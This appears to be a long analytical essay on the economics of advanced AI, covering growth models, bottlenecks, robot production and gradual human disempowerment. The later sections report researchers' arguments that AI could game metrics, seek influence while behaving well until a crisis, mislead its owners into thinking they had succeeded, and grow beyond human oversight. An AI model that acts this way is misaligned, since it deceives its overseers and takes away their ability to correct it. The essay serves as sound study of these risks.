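The fast view starts with automated AI research. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who worked on AI and growth at the research group Epoch AI, put more weight on automation across the whole economy. They argue that research is only one source of growth, and that an AI that could do all of a researcher's job would also have the skills for many other jobs. On their account, most of the economic gain would come from millions of AI workers in ordinary occupations and would not require a burst of AI-run science first.

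The argument depends on what economists call returns to scale. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, because many machines stand idle. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the country can double both its machines and its labour, then use the extra output to double them again.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates this process. Spending on computing power and research improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the additional output pays for more computing power and equipment. The model also assumes that very rapid building is expensive. Growth can speed up well before AI can do everything. The size of the speed-up depends on how much computing power it takes to automate each further group of tasks, which nobody knows.

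The historical record gives this view some support. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that automation has raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which have improved at least three percentage points a year faster. Other sources of productivity growth in the private business sector since 1950, including improvement in workers, add up to roughly zero. However, this automation produced only ordinary growth rates. Erdil and his colleagues would answer that earlier machines still needed people to run them, so the number of workers always limited output.

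The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a reply to Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, also predicts that AI will accelerate science and technology, but its growth forecasts differ from theirs by orders of magnitude.

### Power, minerals, chips and permits

Of the industries that matter most for growth, electricity is the slowest to expand in Binder's model, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Building up four times today's capital stock would also use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would double in 11 months on fossil fuels, about 17 on nuclear power and about 18 on solar panels and batteries. The solar figure is optimistic, because it allows for only four hours of battery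 storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Minerals look like a smaller obstacle. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first few doublings. This barely changes the growth rate, because mining is only about 1% of output. Gold might be harder. The reader who objected to the battery figure also calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although manufacturers would use less as the price rose.

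Of the possible bottlenecks, Binder deals least convincingly with chips. A reader suggested that the most advanced chips could hold up growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to matter much, but he acknowledged that he had not investigated them in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger industry. Chips could still hold up growth despite their small share of spending, because the lack of one essential part can stop a factory. It is also unclear how many chips an automated economy would need. Estimates of the computing power that matches a human brain span a factor of 10,000, and Binder's pessimistic case allows for only a tenfold increase.

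His faster calculations assume that AI removes all regulatory delay, including waits for permits. He expects regulation to slow construction in practice, but thinks some country would allow it because the profits would be so large. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This only works if those workers can do the remaining task.

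Fast growth also requires someone to want the output. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. The fastest-growing economy would mostly make machinery, materials and energy for itself, so its owners would have to keep choosing expansion over consumption. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push them to do so.

### The fastest build-outs so far

Factories have sometimes doubled production of a single product in less than a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, collects cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. The doubling times below follow from the report's growth figures.

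| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

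These wartime examples are weaker precedents for an industrial explosion than they look. The United States built tanks and planes quickly by converting car factories and moving steel and workers from other uses, but an entire economy expanding at once has no other uses to take them from. The wartime record therefore supports a rapid rise in robot production, but not a yearly doubling of all production at once. The synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build even with enormous government funding.

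Recent factories have been built fastest in China. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, while similar projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Data centres can also be built quickly. The AI company xAI said it set up its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but this was inside an existing factory building.

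Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building them would need only around 40,000 workers. Parts would be harder to supply. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and the world's current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers could expand, but McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains that they have little incentive to do so yet, because low orders discourage investment in mass production, which keeps robots expensive and orders low.

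If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, with no significant help from the robots.

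### Robots in 2026

Actual production is much lower and grows unevenly. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. Yearly installations passed 600,000, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 in 2029. Nearly all of these robots are built for specific industrial jobs, and they cannot reproduce themselves.

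The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière put production in 2025 at about 16,000, doubling every six months, but they doubt that the trend is meaningful because few buyers are using the robots for productive work. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely, and manufacturers don't agree on whether a robot with wheels is a humanoid. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

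How the robots are used matters more here than their exact number. Entertainment takes 33.6% of them, data collection and research 27%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, according to Counterpoint's breakdown in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70% go to "industrial and commercial" uses, a broad category that may include shop guides and performers. Carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*.

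Binder argues that robots have been held back by the lack of a mind to control them, not by their hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for half a century, and people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. This is a good argument about arms bolted to a factory floor, but humanoids still have mechanical problems that better AI would not immediately fix. According to Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026), a report from an industry conference in Stuttgart, Siemens put the running time of prototypes at two to four hours, while factories need them for shifts of eight to twelve. In two other industrial projects, motors reportedly overheat after two or three hours. In one of those projects, the robot succeeded 85% of the time at picking up and placing a rubber part.

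Those limits matter for the payback estimates, which depend on robots working day and night. They also show that the worked example's starting point, a million robots that can do every job in a robot factory, is far off. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of humanoids of any kind to reach half a million by 2030.

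## The view that institutions would stretch the change over decades

Even if machines could do most work and factories had all the power and parts they needed, laws, habits and the structure of firms could still slow the change. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor, and Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now. But they reject the idea of a sudden change, and they doubt that a gradual one would end with machines in control.

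### Four steps at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four steps by which a new AI method reaches its full effect on society. Invention produces the method, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, and adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use that product. In the last step, which they now call adaptation, firms, social norms and laws change to take full advantage of it.

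In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology (2026), Narayanan used programming as his example. The models are improving rapidly, and companies have turned them into coding agents. Programmers first let the agents write code with little supervision, then learned more careful ways of working. Organisations might adapt by each writing their own software, and would then hardly need software companies. Narayanan thinks this step will take decades and has not really started, even though programmers took up AI earlier than most people. Factory owners similarly gained little from simply replacing the steam engine with electric power, and took about 40 years to reorganise their factories around electricity.

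Poor reliability is one reason for delay. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A company could safely hand over some work in the first case but not in the second, yet standard tests give the same score in both. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy for models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

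Law and liability slow adoption even when a system works well. In a reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that doctors may ask AI to transcribe their notes, but malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it make decisions about patients. Some changes also require many organisations to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

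Developers also have to learn from real use, and where mistakes can kill people, they can expand that use only gradually. Narayanan notes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, that self-driving cars took decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the fast view in *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which research and everyday use have to inform each other. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption would also slow the technology's development.

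### Obstacles that better AI would not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a highly capable AI could not remove many of these obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. For example, a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of people, and an AI that had redesigned itself would still have to wait for the results.

The same reasoning applies to less regulated work. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's job. Engineers also have to find out what customers need, and to understand, test and maintain what they release. If coding took no time and the rest took as long as before, the same engineers could finish only one and a half times as many projects.

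These examples show that limits exist, but not how tight they are. Trials might take just as long with better AI, but if AI chose more promising drugs, a larger share of trials would produce treatments. AI might also take over the other two-thirds of the engineer's job, which is difficult today mainly because people have to be accountable for the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They wrote that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not count against it. Test scores therefore can't settle whether the forecast is right, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan stood by the framework "unless and until" that happens.

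They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast about AI up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction overall. This is only one forecaster's record, but it supports the claim that knowing what AI can do is little help in predicting what society will do with it.

### Why people would keep control

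Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the crane lifts it. Similarly, AI would do most of the thinking in a job while a person directed it, checked it and took responsibility. He argues that today's agents can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running without human supervision. A general-purpose agent in a hospital would therefore need someone watching it.

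AI could change people's work completely without putting them out of work. AI translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is almost no limit to what people might want translated. The number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted ten years ago that they would be practically extinct within five. These cases are good evidence that a capable system does not necessarily replace workers immediately. They are weaker evidence about a future system that could do everything a translator does, including the extra work.

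Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument for safety. They say that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In their view, benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, and each deployment gives firms, courts and governments a chance to set conditions. They describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. In their account, people keep control partly because they choose to, so the account does not predict what would happen if people chose otherwise.

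The crane comparison works only while the operator can judge the result. Anyone can see a steel beam swinging towards the wrong building, but a manager may be unable to tell whether an AI's merger plan is good. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related objection. It notes that brain power became more important when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what role brain power would have if machines replaced that too. An AI agent could also do damage before deployment if a company tests it with internet access.

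### The arithmetic of weak links

Many economists also expect the change to be slow because of weak links, which are tasks that nobody can yet automate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Aghion, Jones and Jones built this idea into a model of AI and growth in 2019. They found that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

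Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, A and B, and its output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If people produce 1 unit of each, output is 1. If machines then produce ten times as much of A, output rises to 1.82. If they produce unlimited A, 1/A falls to zero and output reaches 2. The first tenfold increase therefore delivers most of the possible gain, and further increases in A can add at most 0.18.

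More generally, if a share *s* of tasks, measured by their previous cost, becomes free and the people who did them do no other work, output can rise to at most 1/(1−*s*) times its old level. If people did every task to begin with and the freed workers are equally good at the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1−*s*) times as many workers, which raises the limit to 1/(1−*s*)². In the two-task example, B doubles and output reaches 4.

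| Share of tasks that becomes free | Ceiling if freed workers stay idle | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if they stay idle and tasks are harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02× | 1.04× | 1.01× |
| 33% | 1.5× | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× |
| 95% | 20× | 400× | 3.6× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× |

The last column uses the central assumption in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) about how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's paper. With idle workers, the general formula for the ceiling is 1/(1−*s*) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would raise output by at most 2% in the harmonic-mean case. Jones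 and Tonetti estimate that all the work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. On their assumption, making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth.

Their evidence for a low σ includes a fall in the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily stand in for everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them. The data come from a 2024 release, so they don't cover the most recent spending on AI.

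The limit disappears as *s* approaches 1, because no human tasks are left to hold output back. Each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks, the harmonic-mean ceiling doubles, or quadruples if the freed workers move to the tasks that are left. In the model, automating half the economy therefore brings small gains, but an industrial explosion is possible as the last tasks are automated. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which they got better at that 5%.

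Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. But not all of these would hold back the rest of the economy, since a steelworks needs wiring but doesn't depend on professional sport. If machines could do everything needed to build and power more machines, that part of the economy could grow very quickly while human services stayed scarce and became expensive.

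### The economists' forecasts

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across the US private sector since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. This future looks practically the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3% of tasks, so economists could tell almost nothing from economic statistics about which was coming.

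In the second future, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, the equations give infinite income shortly before 2060, which means the model stops working.

Both futures depend on estimates of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti got these by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines in the private sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate. Their paper is also a preliminary draft, so the exact growth rates deserve less weight than the reasoning behind them.

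The reasoning allows for much faster growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks sooner. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones from the blogger Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The formula can be used to calculate what happens when *s* reaches 90% or 99%, but not when it will reach those levels.

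Daron Acemoglu's well-known 2024 estimate was lower still. He calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or under 1% in total. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, explain that low estimates like these are based only on recent models, such as GPT-4, and on the assumption that slow adoption and limited demand will restrict the gains. Acemoglu's figure is therefore best understood as an estimate for the AI of its time, and is little guide to the effects of systems that could do most jobs.

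Surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence for any particular length of delay between ability and use, because the gap between the dates they give for each is unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median answer in a 2023 survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which they take to require economic deployment as well. Only a year earlier, the median date for full automation had been 2164, and changes in wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years.

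### Could new firms get around the obstacles?

In a paper on AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment groups Acemoglu with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the patient". The people it calls "the alarmed" worry that AI could replace a whole sequence of tasks, and that competition from companies built around AI could speed up layoffs.

End-to-end replacement matters because a slow task limits output only if the process still needs it. Suppose an insurance claim takes two weeks because it passes through five departments. A system that handled the whole claim would need neither the departments nor the meetings between them. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out, because firms in it can find better ways to do each task on a fixed list but can't drop any. They also tried a version with new products and tasks, though, and say it gave many of the same predictions.

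Narayanan answers that redesigning the process is what took so long with electricity. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to fit straight into existing jobs, but a weaker one if AI can do the redesigning, because part of those 40 years was spent working out what a better factory would look like. AI could shorten that part considerably, but would have less effect on the time needed to change labour laws or persuade managers to give up their departments.

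A new company has no existing departments to give up, so it could start with AI doing nearly all the work and take customers from older competitors. However, a hospital run by AI would need the same licences and face the same lawsuits as any other. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the real bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints, which also apply to new firms. New firms would therefore probably have the greatest advantage in lightly regulated work such as software and marketing, and the least in medicine. Governments could also change the rules, and Binder expects that some country would do so for the profits.

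Another objection is that a slow start tells us little about what comes later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The weak-links arithmetic supports this, because the ceiling rises slowly for most of the way and then very steeply. AI could also be dangerous while growth is still slow. Jones points out that if every link in a chain is essential, breaking one can do great damage, so someone could use AI that was superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system long before AI had made anyone much richer.

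Competition could also hurt firms that wait. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in some fields it mostly produces an arms race. For example, AI makes lawsuits easier to file, so the other side needs more legal work too, and society may gain very little. This is a reasonable argument that output would grow slowly, but it is less reassuring about human control. A law firm that has to answer ten times as many filings has a strong reason to let AI make more of the decisions, whether or not the economy grows.

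## The view that control could pass to machines gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many choices, each sensible for whoever makes it, could leave people permanently unable to steer the economy, culture or government. This could happen even if AI never improved suddenly or sought power. For example, a law firm might let AI make more decisions because its opponents already do, and its lawyers would then decide less than before without anyone having seized power.

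Kulveit and colleagues first explain why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or refusing to buy. But institutions also can't run without people's work, taxes and consent, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

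### What institutions need people for

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up around 60% for over a century. Companies sell coffee because coffee drinkers have money, and most of them have money because they work. If AI did the work, most of that money would stop reaching them, and a strike would no longer stop production.

Employers would have several reasons to switch from human workers to AI. A company that insisted on human review would be slower than one that didn't. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but so far face few equivalents for AI systems. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so employers would find fewer qualified applicants and turn to AI sooner.

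People could lose influence even while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects different values from the work of people without AI, the economy could drift away from what people want before AI replaces workers.

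Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed people to believe them and pass them on. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, which limited the harm. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like it. The harm was small, but an idea that machines reproduce easily could spread whether or not it helped anyone.

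Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats people badly enough risks losing the loyalty of an army drawn from the same population. Automated police and weapons would remove both restraints.

### Why one loss leads to another

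Governments regulate companies and voters restrain governments, so a healthy institution may be able to correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they read.

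*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because people's values shape how they vote and what rules they want for business. That order is plausible but far from established. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms changed politics within a decade, but the work it cites dates from 2014, too early to cover most of that decade. The spiral could equally begin with companies replacing workers.

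### From advice to decisions nobody can review

A hypothetical tax authority shows how one step could lead to the next. It has 1,000 inspectors, who can each properly check ten decisions a day.

| Step | Decisions a day | Share inspectors can check | What it would take to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests which tax returns to examine | 10,000 | 100% | Ignore the suggestions |
| AI drafts decisions and inspectors sign them | 50,000 | 20% | Handle fewer cases, or hire 4,000 inspectors |
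| AI decides and inspectors check a sample | 1,000,000 | 1% | Handle far fewer cases, or hire 99,000 inspectors |
| AI also hears appeals and drafts the tax rules | 1,000,000 | 1%, under rules few inspectors understand | Hire the inspectors and rewrite the rules |

By the third step, the government has come to rely on the extra revenue, and few people have trained as inspectors in years. Companies also use AI to find gaps in the rules, so the authority would lose money as soon as it switched off its own system.

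People could keep control of an AI even if it made too many decisions for them to check each one. Inspectors could check a random sample of 10,000 decisions a day to measure very accurately how often the AI made mistakes they could recognise, and managers could then have it corrected. The fourth step is more serious because inspectors could no longer recognise many of the mistakes, and the only practical way to check one AI system would be to use another. Ministers might still sign every new tax law but be unable to tell whether it was good.

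### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives two reasons why such systems might stop doing what people intended. One is that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. If the tax authority rewarded its AI for reducing complaints, the AI might make complaining nearly impossible.

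Christiano argued that people would fix the early failures by choosing better measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated to work out themselves, and people would hand that job to AI as well. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

Christiano's other reason is that ordinary training could produce AI systems that seek influence. He thought this very plausible, though he did not know how often it would happen. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Such systems might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. Or there might be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders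 would find one day that nobody carried out their orders.

Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't depend on this second kind of failure, because institutions could gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system did what its user asked. Both accounts, however, assume there is time for AI to spread through society. Christiano noted that if AI improved fast enough, the trouble would start before companies had deployed it widely, and the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory.

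### What happens to labour's share of income

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth eventually stops, from supplementary work. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, which removes the weak links that limit growth in Jones's models. People might keep some supplementary work because replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

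In the simplest version, every kind of work is a bottleneck. Let *Q* be the economy's computing power and *H* the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do. Then

output = A × (Q + H)

where *A* is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. A worker is worth exactly the computing power that she saves. If it would cost $40 an hour to run an AI that did her job, she can earn $40 an hour, however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is therefore H / (Q + H), and it falls towards zero as *Q* grows. The table measures everything in units of what people could produce alone.

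| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Nobody in the table gets poorer. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, but they would stop rising with the economy, and almost all income would go to the owners of computers.

His figures also suggest that this could take a long time. He puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion would take 16 to 23 more doublings. By his figures, computing power has doubled about every 1.8 years since 2007, and at that rate labour's share would fall to 50% after roughly 30 to 40 years. Better software could make this much faster, because a job might need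 far less computing power than a brain has. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a lot of it. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. In his model, people also earn exactly what their work adds to output, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income.

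### States that live on oil

If labour's share fell that far, governments could no longer rely on wage taxes, which raise more when people are healthy and well educated. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such governments with rentier states, which get most of their money from a resource such as oil and can neglect most of their people without losing revenue.

Economists and political scientists have written hundreds of books and articles about this "resource curse". Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that much of this work links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. But oil does not determine how a country develops. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, early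 childhood deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

One explanation is that the rulers of Oman and other Gulf monarchies faced credible threats of revolt and built welfare states in response. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the oil comparison more carelessly, listing Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, which was one of the fastest in the world.

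Norway is the most hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The richest democracies might therefore resist the curse. However, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its army. Oil states don't show what would happen if a government needed its people for almost nothing, because none has reached that point.

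AI also differs from oil in a way that could help, because an oil field has one owner, while competing AI companies might drive prices down and leave little profit to hoard. But oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and AI would not give them that reason. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. A steep rise in the share that comes from AI companies would be a warning. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

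### Owners and voters

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence relative to the rest of the economy, even if they still own the machines and stay rich for a long time. If all income went to the owners of computers, households with shares in them could live very well, but their share of total wealth could still shrink. Suppose a family spends part of its investment income and its savings grow by 5% a year, while the economy grows by 15%. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy's wealth has fallen by 84%.

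They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. This shows that owning the old economy does not guarantee control of the new one, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because the landowners lost power to other people. Christiano raises a more direct worry, that shareholders might try to use their profits to change the world and end up surrounded by AI advisers who only persuade them that they have succeeded.

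*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies owned by people but run by AI systems. One of its replies to the charge that such companies would speed up human disempowerment is that a human owner has no reason to let the AI spend the company's money on its own aims. Ownership is a safeguard as long as the owner can see what the AI is doing and a court will enforce her rights, so it depends on people keeping control of the state.

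Votes might protect people even if their work didn't. Pensioners have left the workforce, and governments still take care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues would expect elections to continue, but with politicians relying on AI to advise them, write the laws and explain them. The protection pensioners have also depends on people counting the votes, staffing the courts and commanding the police, because a government that ignored an election today would need many of them to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, voters would need some other way to make a government leave office.

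### Warnings and second thoughts

AI systems that really served their users could warn them that they were losing control, which is a good objection to the idea that people would drift into disempowerment without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues even propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. Christiano would reply that developers can easily train an adviser to be persuasive or reassuring, but have more trouble training one to help people work out what is true.

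An honest warning might not be enough either. The head of the law firm may know that the profession is handing too much to AI, but if she alone stops, her clients will leave. She needs an agreement with her competitors or a law that binds every firm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such rules to be mostly temporary, because the more money a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. Countries that adopted the rules could also fall behind those that did not.

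People could also take back the powers they had delegated, at least at first, as the tax authority's first two steps show. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano argued that they could no longer do so once they had delegated to something like 100 billion AI workers. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers together would be powerful enough to stop them.

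However, people can depend on machines without losing control of them. Modern cities can't function without electricity, yet governments still regulate power companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a country that kept trained inspectors and regularly practised working without its AI would be much safer than one that used the same AI but did neither.

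### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in history people organise, protest and change course. He thinks the biggest disruption might come before advanced AI does, because people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their livelihoods could similarly cause a political crisis. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

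Jedlička is right that the account says little about conflict, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss why attempts to resist might fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be poorly directed. Conflict could slow the transfer of control if mass protests led to strict laws, but it could also speed it up, because a war would give governments a strong reason to let AI make military decisions faster than people can.

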